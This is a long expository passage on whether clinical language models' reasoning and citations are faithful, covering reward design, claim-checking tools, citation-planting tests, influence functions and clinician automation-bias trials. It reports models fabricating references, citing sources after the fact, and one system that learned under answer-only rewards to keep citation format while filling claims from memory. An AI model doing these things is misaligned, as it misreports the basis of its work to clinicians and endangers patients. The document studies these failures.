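Developers can also reward a model for basing its reasoning on the patient's details. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions to write an analysis followed by a conclusion. A response could earn up to 12 points:

$$r = 10\,r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{reasoning}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{consistency}}$$

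A correct answer earned 10 points, and following the required format earned 1. Referring back to the analysis in the conclusion and avoiding irrelevant text, such as words in another language, earned 0.5 each. Correctness made up most of the possible total, but the training compared five responses to the same question with one another. When all five were right or all five were wrong, the smaller rewards determined which ones the model learned to imitate.

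Language models measured "faithfulness" by counting the distinct claims in each response that were medically accurate and fitted the case. The table compares the original model with the final one, which was trained first on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and then with rewards.

| Question set | Accuracy | Accurate, case-aligned claims per response | Unsupported or invented claims per response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
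| MedQA | 42.0% → 53.1% | 6.38 → 12.95 | 0.69 → 0.76 |
| MedMCQA | 46.8% → 58.1% | 4.66 → 9.15 | 0.40 → 0.66 |
| MedXpertQA | 10.5% → 16.1% | 6.25 → 10.66 | 0.69 → 0.79 |

With the new rewards, the final model was 2 to 9 percentage points more accurate than one that had the same preparation but was rewarded mainly for correct answers. Invented claims became rarer relative to accurate ones, but the number of invented claims per response rose slightly.

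None of these measures tests faithfulness in the sense used here. Counting accurate claims measures justification, or how well the text agrees with the case and with medical knowledge. A model could score highly by choosing an answer immediately and then listing relevant findings. Rewarding a conclusion for citing the analysis might make the answer depend on the analysis, or might only teach the model to repeat phrases from it.

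One of the researchers' examples would make a good test. In it, a woman who had radiation and chemotherapy for breast cancer now has a suspected lymphoma, and the model correctly identifies the radiation as the risk factor. An investigator could change the analysis to say that she had only surgery and let the model continue from there. If it still identified radiation without correcting the altered statement, its answer probably did not depend on that part of the analysis.

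### Handing the rule to ordinary software

A developer can avoid the question of whether a model followed a rule by having ordinary software apply it. *Critique of impure reason* includes medical calculators among the tools that language models can call on. For apixaban, the language model would extract the patient's age, weight and creatinine, and a short program would count the criteria:

$$c = [\text{age} \ge 80] + [\text{weight} \le 60] + [\text{creatinine} \ge 1.5]$$

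Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The program returns 2.5 mg if $c$ is at least 2, and 5 mg otherwise. For Xu's patient, the values 82, 58 and 1.7 give $c = 3$, so the dose is 2.5 mg twice daily. The model in Xu's case extracted these values correctly but got the criteria wrong, so this design would probably have prevented the error.

The calculation itself shows how the dose was produced. Anyone can read the rule and run it again with the same values to get the same dose, and there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful. But the language model still handles the steps before and after the calculation.

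| Step | Performed by | Result | Possible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extract the values | Language model | 82, 58, 1.7 | Uses an old creatinine result, or reads pounds as kilograms |
| Choose the rule | Language model | Apixaban for atrial fibrillation | Mistakes the drug or the reason for treatment |
| Apply the rule | Ordinary software | 3 criteria met, 2.5 mg | The rule is out of date or incomplete |
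| Write the recommendation | Language model | "2.5 mg twice daily" | Misstates the result |

An error in choosing the rule could be particularly hard to spot. The three criteria apply to stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation, not to treating an existing clot, but the program would apply them in the same way to a patient being treated for a clot. A developer can remove the last risk by having the software insert the dose directly into the text.

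The effect of extraction errors depends on the patient. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of misreading each value badly enough to change whether it meets its criterion, and that the errors are independent. Xu's patient meets all three criteria, so the dose is wrong only if the model misreads at least two values, which happens about 0.7% of the time. For a similar patient who weighs 75 kg and meets only two criteria, the dose would be wrong about 9.3% of the time. However, a clinician can check three numbers against the record in seconds, which is much easier than checking a paragraph of reasoning.

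Software can also detect when it lacks the information to decide. If the weight is missing but the age and creatinine both meet their criteria, the dose is 2.5 mg whatever the patient weighs. If only the age meets its criterion, the program can stop and prompt for the weight, whereas a language model might proceed with an assumed value.

The main objection is that few clinical tasks are like this. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*, note that traditional rule-based tools often perform poorly when information is incomplete or conflicting, or when a decision depends on context and complex trade-offs. These are common reasons for wanting a language model. Hospitals most often use generative models to draft visit notes, and no published rule determines which of a patient's remarks belong in a note or how to word them.

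Developers can still have separate software supply parts of a document, such as the apixaban dose and kidney function estimate in a discharge summary, each with its own trace. But the language model would decide which events from a ten-day stay to mention, and a reader could not trace an omission to any rule.

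## Tracing statements to patient records, publications and training data

When free text is not generated by rules, developers can link each statement to a record entry or publication where the reader can check it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a system should refuse to answer or ask a person for more information when it has too little, because fluent text can hide the fact that information is missing.

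Another of Xu's hypothetical cases shows the appeal of such links. A sepsis-warning system recommends antibiotics for a patient recovering from surgery, on the grounds that a blood marker called lactate rose from 2.1 to 3.8 in six hours. The patient takes the antibiotics and develops a serious bowel infection. The model had made up both lactate values. Someone could have caught this without understanding the model, by searching the patient's laboratory results and finding neither value.

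### Checking one claim at a time

A checking program typically works in four steps. It splits the output into single claims, searches for evidence about each one, judges whether the evidence supports the claim, and shows the reader the verdict with a link. For the apixaban recommendation, the results might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The patient is 82 years old | Date of birth in the record | Supported |
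| The patient's creatinine is 1.7 mg/dL | Laboratory result | Supported |
| The patient does not meet the criteria for a lower dose | Prescribing information, plus age, weight and creatinine | Contradicted |
| A guideline contains the quoted wording | None | Not addressed |

The program can detect a contradiction with the third claim only if it searches both the record and the prescribing information, because the record contains the patient's values but not the criteria.

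Each step can introduce errors. One model split a sentence about several tests and their combined results into claims that included "The transthoracic echocardiogram showed no evidence of orbital cellulitis". An echocardiogram is an ultrasound of the heart, and orbital cellulitis is an infection around the eye. The search can miss the relevant entry, and the judge, usually another language model, can misread it. Judges also need the source text. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) found that language models accepted false citations when they had no outside data to check them against. Even with the right sources, a judge may count the same evidence twice. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models give too much credit to several publications from one trial.

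### Hospital summaries and the patient's record

The echocardiogram example comes from *VeriFact* (2025), in which Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues tested this process on summaries of hospital stays. They used the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified intensive-care data. For each patient, they took the physician's original summary and had Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, write another from the clinical notes. They split the summaries into 13,290 statements, some whole sentences and others single claims. Three clinicians labelled each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the patient's other notes. The labelling took 25 clinicians a total of 1,618 hours, so a hospital could hardly check its summaries this way by hand.

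VeriFact, the researchers' program, retrieved up to 50 facts from the record for each statement and had the same Llama model choose a label. In one case, a model-written summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for a patient's intubation. According to the nursing notes, the patient was intubated for a procedure, and VeriFact labelled the claim not supported. A busy reader could easily miss this error because the patient did have septic shock and was intubated.

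On model-written summaries, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' final labels for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. The comparison somewhat favours VeriFact, because the final labels came from a majority vote and further discussion, which removes many individual mistakes. An individual clinician might also agree with those labels more often than with a colleague.

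High overall agreement can also hide poor performance on the statements that matter most. Most statements in the model-written summaries were supported, and clinicians found those easy to label. When at least one clinician chose "not supported" for a statement in these summaries, agreement was only 31% to 34%. In the configuration examined in detail, VeriFact never labelled a model-written sentence as "not addressed", although that label is meant for statements with no basis in the record. It was better at recognising supported statements than at distinguishing contradicted statements from invented ones.

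VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true. If a physician copied a wrong diagnosis into a note, VeriFact can retrieve that note as support, even if a later note corrects it.

### Visit notes and recorded conversations

Ambient documentation software can link the sentences of a visit note to the recorded conversation. A clinician who doubts a sentence can open the matching passage of the transcript without replaying the whole visit. But the transcript is produced by speech-recognition software, which also makes mistakes. If a patient says "fifteen milligrams" and the software writes "fifty", the note will match the transcript, and the clinician can find the error only by listening to the audio.

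A recording also lacks anything that nobody said aloud. A physician might examine a patient's abdomen in silence and then add "abdomen soft" to the note. A program that checks the note against the recording would find no support for the phrase, just as if the model had invented the examination.

VeriFact had a similar problem with the physicians' own summaries, which drew on bedside discussions and notes that were missing from the dataset. Even when the researchers combined the two negative labels, its labels matched the clinicians' on only 79.2% of single claims. Chung and colleagues expect performance to fall towards this level if clinicians add their own knowledge to a model's draft. The program may be unable to confirm these additions even when they improve the note.

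### What the links cannot show

Links to sources cannot reveal omissions. A discharge summary can leave out a penicillin allergy and still have a correct link for every sentence. VeriFact also checks only what a summary contains, so it would not detect that something important was missing.

Finding omissions requires a list of what the output should include. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) used such lists to measure how many of the required statements appeared in answers to medical questions generated with and without retrieval.

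| Evidence for the required statement | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

Retrieval made answers more complete when the system found the evidence and the model cited it. Otherwise, the models left out statements they would have included without retrieval. Giving a model sources to cite can therefore cause omissions as well as prevent errors. For a ten-day hospital stay, someone would first have to decide which of the many record entries belong on the list.

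### Whether the cited publication exists

A citation to a publication can fail because the source does not exist, does not support the claim, or supports the claim but did not influence it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that even a supporting source may be inadequate for the reader's purpose, for example because it is out of date or is based on a different population.

Systems that search for publications before answering seem to have largely solved the problem of invented sources. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence, a search-based tool for clinicians, gave in response to 150 prompts, and confirmed none as fabricated. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026) compared OpenEvidence with general chatbots on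 questions about surgery for a birth defect of the penis. The table shows its results for four of the five systems.

| System | References | Verifiable | General mention of a guideline | Fabricated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenEvidence | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 3 | 34 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 5 | 21 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 4 | 20 | 13 |

The reviewers counted any article they could not find as fabricated. Most of the chatbots' references named a guideline too vaguely for a reader to look it up.

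Ahmed and colleagues found a less obvious failure when they asked models to cite PubMed identifiers, the numbers that a US government database assigns to medical papers. Across 36 cases of rare neuromuscular disease, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577 identifiers. Only 5.9% did not exist, but 78.9% belonged to papers in unrelated fields. The study counted the remaining 15.3% as relevant only because the papers concerned neuromuscular disease. PubMed has tens of millions of entries, so a made-up number will often match some paper. A clinician who checks only that the paper exists would usually be falsely reassured.

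These models appear to have cited from memory, so the result does not apply to systems that search for sources before answering. Ahmed and colleagues also argue that traceability requires a knowledge graph, because a model given similar source material as plain text produced no verifiable citations. But that text lacked PubMed identifiers, so the model had none to copy. The experiment shows that identifiers need to be supplied with the text, which doesn't require a graph.

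### Whether it supports the claim

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe SourceCheckup, a program that measures how well cited sources support a model's statements. They used it to check about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that their sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers were not fully supported.

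An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), describes the method in detail. GPT-4 wrote questions from pages on the Mayo Clinic website, the physicians' reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum. It then split each answer into statements and compared every statement with every source the answer cited. Its verdicts matched the consensus of three doctors on 88% of 284 statement-source pairs.

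SourceCheckup was lenient in counting a statement as supported if any source in the answer supported it, even if the model had cited a different source for that statement. An unsupported statement may still be true, so the figures do not measure how often the models' statements were wrong. The unsupported statements seem to have been concentrated in certain answers. About half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported, but if 30% of statements were unsupported and spread randomly across answers, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported.

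These models are now old, but newer ones still make unsupported claims. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with standard retrieval, and found that 17.7% to 20.5% of their claims either had no citation or had one that did not support them. The rate was 31.8% for one system after training that rewarded only correct final answers. That system had learned to keep the citation format while filling in claims from memory.

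Ahmed and colleagues' own system cited only real papers in the right field. When a language model compared 200 of its claims with the abstracts they cited, 53% of the abstracts stated the claim, 1% contradicted it, and 46% covered the topic without stating it. The researchers report 99% agreement because they count that 46% as successes. Some of the full papers may state the claim, but a clinician would have to read them to find out. The system attached citations to only 37% of its claims. The researchers consider the rest traceable because the system stores all the evidence it gave the model, but that evidence came from an average of 199 papers per case.

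Physicians' preferences cannot replace this kind of checking. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 US physicians compare answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The 620 questions came from physicians who used OpenEvidence, and the company sent out the surveys. OpenEvidence had its largest lead on source quality, where its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 38.8 percentage points. However, the physicians in this main analysis saw the answers without their citations. Others saw the citations and gave broadly similar ratings, but the median time per submission was 127 seconds, too short to read many of the sources. The study is reasonable evidence that physicians prefer OpenEvidence's answers, but it does not show how often the cited papers support those answers.

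### Whether it influenced the claim

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers a question about a drug interaction from memory and then cites a retrieved document that happens to agree. A clinician can use the citation to check the answer, but it does not show why the model gave it. If the hospital later corrected the document, the model's answer might stay the same.

The basic test is to remove the document and see whether the model still makes the claim. *SelfCite* (2025) measures the change in the claim's probability and adds a second test that keeps only the cited text:

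$$\text{necessity} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

Here $r$ is the claim, $C$ is all the text the model received, $E$ is the cited part, and $C \setminus E$ is everything else. A high necessity score means removing the cited text makes the claim much less likely. This is similar to the drop in probability measured earlier for regions of a scan. If a model cites the apixaban label for the claim that the patient needs 2.5 mg, but the claim is just as likely without it, the score is zero.

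A score of zero may mean that the model learned the rule in training or that another retrieved document repeats it. Removing every document that contains the rule would distinguish these explanations. Testing many combinations of documents takes a lot of computation, though. *ContextCite* (2024) describes a method that does this with 32 times the computation needed to generate the original answer.

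Documents that a model doesn't cite can still affect its output. In one example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model correctly answered that two film-makers had the same nationality and cited the right two documents. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or its citations. Checking only the citations would have found nothing wrong, though this is a single case and a changed citation is less serious than a changed answer.

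Changing a document can be more informative than removing it. If the cited label is edited to give a different creatinine threshold, a model that relied on it should change its claim or use other evidence. Ahmed and colleagues planted errors in this way and report that their system resisted 80% of them. This is reassuring for safety, but it also suggests that the planted text often did not determine what the model wrote. Other evidence may have outweighed it, or the model may have relied on its training.

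### How often models add citations afterwards

The best-known rate of unfaithful citation comes from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They took a few words from an answer by Command R+, a model trained to cite its sources, and added them to a document that the model had not cited for that statement. If the citation moved to the altered document, they took this as a sign that the model was matching words rather than citing what it had used. Citations moved in 12% of cases when the altered document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. The 57% applies to one model and one kind of planted text, although people sometimes quote it as the share of all citations that are unfaithful.

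Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available.

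| Question set | Statements tested | Citations that moved to the altered passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 864 | 2.9% |

These rates are much lower than 57%, but the model, the choice of words and the scoring all differed, so it is unclear which explains the gap. Khan and Bhuyan also show why such tests need a control. When they planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another statement, it cited those passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. It did so every time without the planted words, so the high rate was not evidence that the planted words led to the citations.

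They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's, and one agent did slightly worse. The study could probably have detected a change of 7 percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller effect of this training.

The planting test can err in both directions. The altered passage contains part of the claim, so citing it is partly reasonable. Even when the citation stays the same, the cited passage may not have influenced the answer. None of the questions were specifically medical, so the rates may not hold for a clinical tool.

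Some systems are designed to add or change citations after generating the text. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a program that checks whether each cited source supports its sentence. If the source does not, the program looks for another retrieved passage that does and cites it instead, leaving the sentence unchanged. This gives the reader a better source to check, but the new citation does not show where the sentence came from.

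### Searching the training data

If removing every retrieved document leaves a claim unchanged, the claim probably came from the model's training. Directly testing the effect of a training document is much harder than testing that of a retrieved one, because it requires retraining the model without it.

Text matching is an alternative that takes less computation. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, built OLMoTrace, which searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for long passages that match an answer word for word. If an OLMo model had written the rationale in the apixaban case, an investigator could search for the supposed guideline wording. A match would show that the wording was in the training data, perhaps on an unreliable website. No match would suggest that the model had composed it.

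A match does not show that the model learned the claim from the matching document. Thousands of web pages may repeat the dosing instructions from the apixaban label, and the model may have learned them from any of those pages, or from paraphrases that the search would miss. Common phrases can also match documents on unrelated subjects.

Influence functions instead estimate how an output's probability would change if one training document counted slightly more. In a simplified form, the influence of document $z$ on output $r$ for input $x$ is

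$$I(z, r) = \nabla_\theta \log p(r \mid x)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p(z)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction of change in the model's parameters $\theta$ that would make the document more probable, and the gradient on the left is the same for the output. The matrix $H$ describes how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each change to the parameters. If the two directions align after adjusting for $H$, the score is positive, and giving the document more weight should make the output more likely.

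The scores rarely identify a single source, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model outputs the average of the doses in its ten training documents, nine of which give 5 mg and one 2.5 mg. Its output is 4.75 mg. The method estimates that removing the 2.5 mg document would raise the output by 0.225 mg (the true figure is 0.25 mg), while removing any one of the others would lower it by only 0.025 mg (the true figure is 0.028 mg). The most influential document is therefore the one that disagrees with the rest. The other nine keep the output close to 5 mg, but they all have the same small score, so the output can't be attributed to any one of them.

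A language model learns each common medical fact from far more than nine documents, and it also depends on all the text from which it learned grammar and how to answer a question. The estimates are also rougher, because $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter and researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum, which is generally not true for large models. Influence scores can still suggest which documents to examine, especially for rare facts, but confirming that those documents mattered requires retraining the model without them.

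Both methods require the training data, and influence functions also require the model's parameters. The Allen Institute publishes the data and parameters of its OLMo models. Google has released MedGemma's parameters but not all of its training data, so outsiders cannot trace its outputs to everything it was trained on. For closed commercial models, only the developer can run either method, and outsiders may not even know what kinds of text the developer used. According to *OpenEvidence*, a review of the tool, public knowledge of its training data comes from the company's founder, who has said that it included government medical publications and, later, licensed journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A physician can open every paper that OpenEvidence cites but cannot search its training data.

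## Whether clinicians need explanations and use them well

A physician can check the papers that OpenEvidence cites without knowing how the model chose its words, but people disagree about whether that is enough. The argument for checkable outputs assumes that clinicians should act only on outputs whose basis they can check, and that checking the basis requires knowing the reasons that produced the output. Some philosophers reject the first premise. The second depends partly on how clinicians use explanations, which researchers have tested.

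### Accuracy without understanding

Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Critics of premise 1 argue that a model's proven accuracy can likewise be enough to justify using it without an explanation.

They add that a convincing explanation can be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed this was false. Choosing a readable model over a more accurate one could also harm patients, because the less accurate model misses more disease. Rudin doubts that this choice is usually necessary.

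The two sides draw different lessons from a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It ranked patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. The researchers therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. Defenders of accuracy reply that the prediction was right for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care, which nobody had validated. That is true, but reading the model exposed the problem early, whereas a trial of this use might have exposed it only after some patients with asthma had gone without intensive care.

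Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base trust on the reliability of the process that produces the results. In their example, a system calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing a dose is right if the system gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow its calculations. In simplified form, their definition is

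$$P(\text{next result right} \mid \text{reliable process}) > P(\text{next result right} \mid \text{unreliable process that has been lucky})$$

They give four kinds of evidence for reliability: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether results depend on quirks of the model, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. The inequality sets no minimum level of reliability. A process that is right 60% of the time satisfies it when compared with one that is right 50% of the time, though neither is reliable enough to choose a chemotherapy dose.

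Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining an opaque model with a second program doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to explain the second program. But an investigator can test an explanation without understanding the program that produced it, by changing the input or a written step and watching the output, as in the apixaban example.

Their conclusion is more limited than their title suggests. They hold that reliability justifies believing a result but not acting on it. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby is likely to develop a serious infection. Some physicians would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the warning and put safety first, so more accurate predictions would not settle their disagreement.

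### What a track record leaves out

A trial's results describe a group, and the patient a clinician is treating may be an exception. Suppose 5% of patients have poor kidney function, and a dosing model is right for 60% of them and 99% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 97%, but that figure is a poor guide to the safety of its advice for an 82-year-old with a raised creatinine. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, therefore advises readers to check whether a study included patients like theirs and how the tool performed in subgroups.

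Testing subgroups solves part of this problem, but no trial can include every unusual combination of illnesses. Even for a patient whose combination was not tested, a clinician may not need the model's reasons. Suppose a cardiologist knows that the patient will have surgery tomorrow and that nobody has entered this in the record. The cardiologist already has grounds to question a recommendation for an anticoagulant, and a list of the information the model received would be enough to confirm that the surgery was missing.

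The comparison with drugs is also limited because software changes. Aspirin is the same molecule it was a century ago, but a company can update a language model overnight, and Afolabi and colleagues include changes in performance after updates among the risks of medical models. A hospital cannot assume that last year's trial applies to this year's version. An explanation of how the old version worked might not apply either, so updates are mainly a reason to test again.

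Patients may also be owed reasons. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that opaque systems conflict with the ideal of doctor and patient deciding together using shared information. Durán and Jongsma reply that physicians need to explain what a recommended treatment would mean for the patient, not how the algorithm works, and that the system should offer several suitable treatments. This seems right for apixaban, where a doctor can justify a 2.5 mg dose from the label. It is less satisfactory when a model predicts future illness from a scan and no doctor can see why, because the doctor can then offer the patient little more than the model's track record.

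Finally, developers have reason to want faithful explanations, because errors are hard to correct if nobody knows what caused them. This does not mean that a physician needs an explanation before approving each order.

### When the system is more accurate than the checker

Recent results make premise 1 harder to defend. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of a system called MAI-DxO. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes it as diagnosing patients step by step. It asks questions and orders tests before settling on a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

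On these figures, a generalist who overruled the system whenever they disagreed would usually be replacing a correct diagnosis. The system was wrong in 17% of the hard cases. Even if the doctors had been right in all of those, only the system would have been right in another 64%. So when exactly one of them was right, it would have been the system almost four times out of five.

The comparison favours MAI-DxO in some ways, since a hospital would normally refer such hard cases to specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and did not establish how patients would fare. A physician can also check which tests MAI-DxO ordered and what they showed, even without knowing why it ordered them.

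An earlier trial suggests that physicians can fail to benefit from an accurate model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised physicians to use their usual resources with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 participants had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. The physicians may have rejected good advice or not asked for it, so the result doesn't show that checking the model's advice was the problem.

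Utah is relying on staged review by physicians instead of explanations. *Becker's Hospital Review* reported in October 2026 that the state had approved a pilot in which a system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the system's decisions afterwards, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

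This is close to what Durán and Jongsma recommend, because trust grows with the record of successes. Reviewing this many prescriptions is enough to detect common errors but not rare ones. If reviewers found no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (a system with that rate would get through 100 prescriptions without a serious error about 5% of the time). After 500 without a serious error, the limit would be about 0.6%, which may be acceptable for acne creams but not for anticoagulants.

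### Better decisions, more trust and fewer missed errors

An explanation can improve clinicians' decisions, increase their trust in the model, or help them detect its errors. Studies often measure only one of these, and an improvement in one does not imply an improvement in the others. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and that clinicians who reject wrong advice always find the right answer. An explanation that is persuasive but contains no useful information might have these effects:

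| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct advice followed | 63 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong advice followed | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Correct decisions overall | 66 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

Clinicians' decisions improve by 16 points because they trust a mostly accurate model more, but they catch fewer of its errors. Researchers have to look at cases where the model is wrong to separate these effects.

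*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) studied 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. They saw two cases without a model and six with one, and half of the participants also saw heat maps. In three of the six cases, the model was deliberately biased. One biased version gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

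| Advice shown | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
| --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made no difference. The results are compatible with a modest benefit, but not with one large enough to cancel the harm.

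These maps were not obviously misleading. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that highlighted bones instead of lungs because the model was using low bone density as a sign of age. The map showed the real problem, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. A faithful explanation is not enough if readers don't understand what it implies. Jabbour and colleagues did not compare giving clinicians explanations with giving them an independent way to check the diagnosis, which would test premise 2 more directly.

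### A bare answer, a ranked list or step-by-step reasoning

Written reasoning should be easier to understand than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases with CT or MRI images. One group received no advice. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning.

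| Format | Accuracy of GPT-4's first answer | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Wrong first answers that radiologists followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare answer | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

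Radiologists made the best decisions when given step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning helping radiologists recognise the model's errors. The last column supports that explanation only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare answer.

Part of the benefit over a bare answer may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it wrote out its reasoning. Written-out reasoning still had a significant advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It had no significant advantage when they kept only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, but this left out the cases where advice mattered most.

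Radiologists also seem to have paid little attention to whether the reasoning was correct. When the step-by-step output reached the right diagnosis, they followed it 91% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94% if it was not. They may have recognised the diagnosis themselves, in which case a faulty explanation would not have deterred them. They rated all three formats about equally helpful, so their ratings did not reflect the differences in their decisions.

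The trial also bears on premise 1. In 100 cases with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 would be right in 80. Radiologists would reject five to seven of those correct answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Even so, the model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. Detecting an error helps a patient only if someone then finds the right answer or orders another test, and at most about half of those 14 rejections can have led to the right diagnosis. In the rest, the radiologists replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

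Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, measured the effects of a model's answers and its reasoning separately. Each of 28 Chinese physicians diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases from their records, again after seeing the model's ten suggested diagnoses, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. The suggestions significantly improved the physicians' diagnoses, mainly among the less experienced, but the reasoning added no significant improvement.

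When the list did not contain the right disease, doctors' diagnoses rarely improved, and the reasoning did not help. This is weak evidence of harm, because a list that omits the right disease can't be expected to lead doctors to it. The doctors rated the model lower in these cases, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they had noticed the error before then.

### Doctors given wrong advice

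Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice too readily, can be strong even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated and its error rate was high, so these figures are not estimates of how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in practice.

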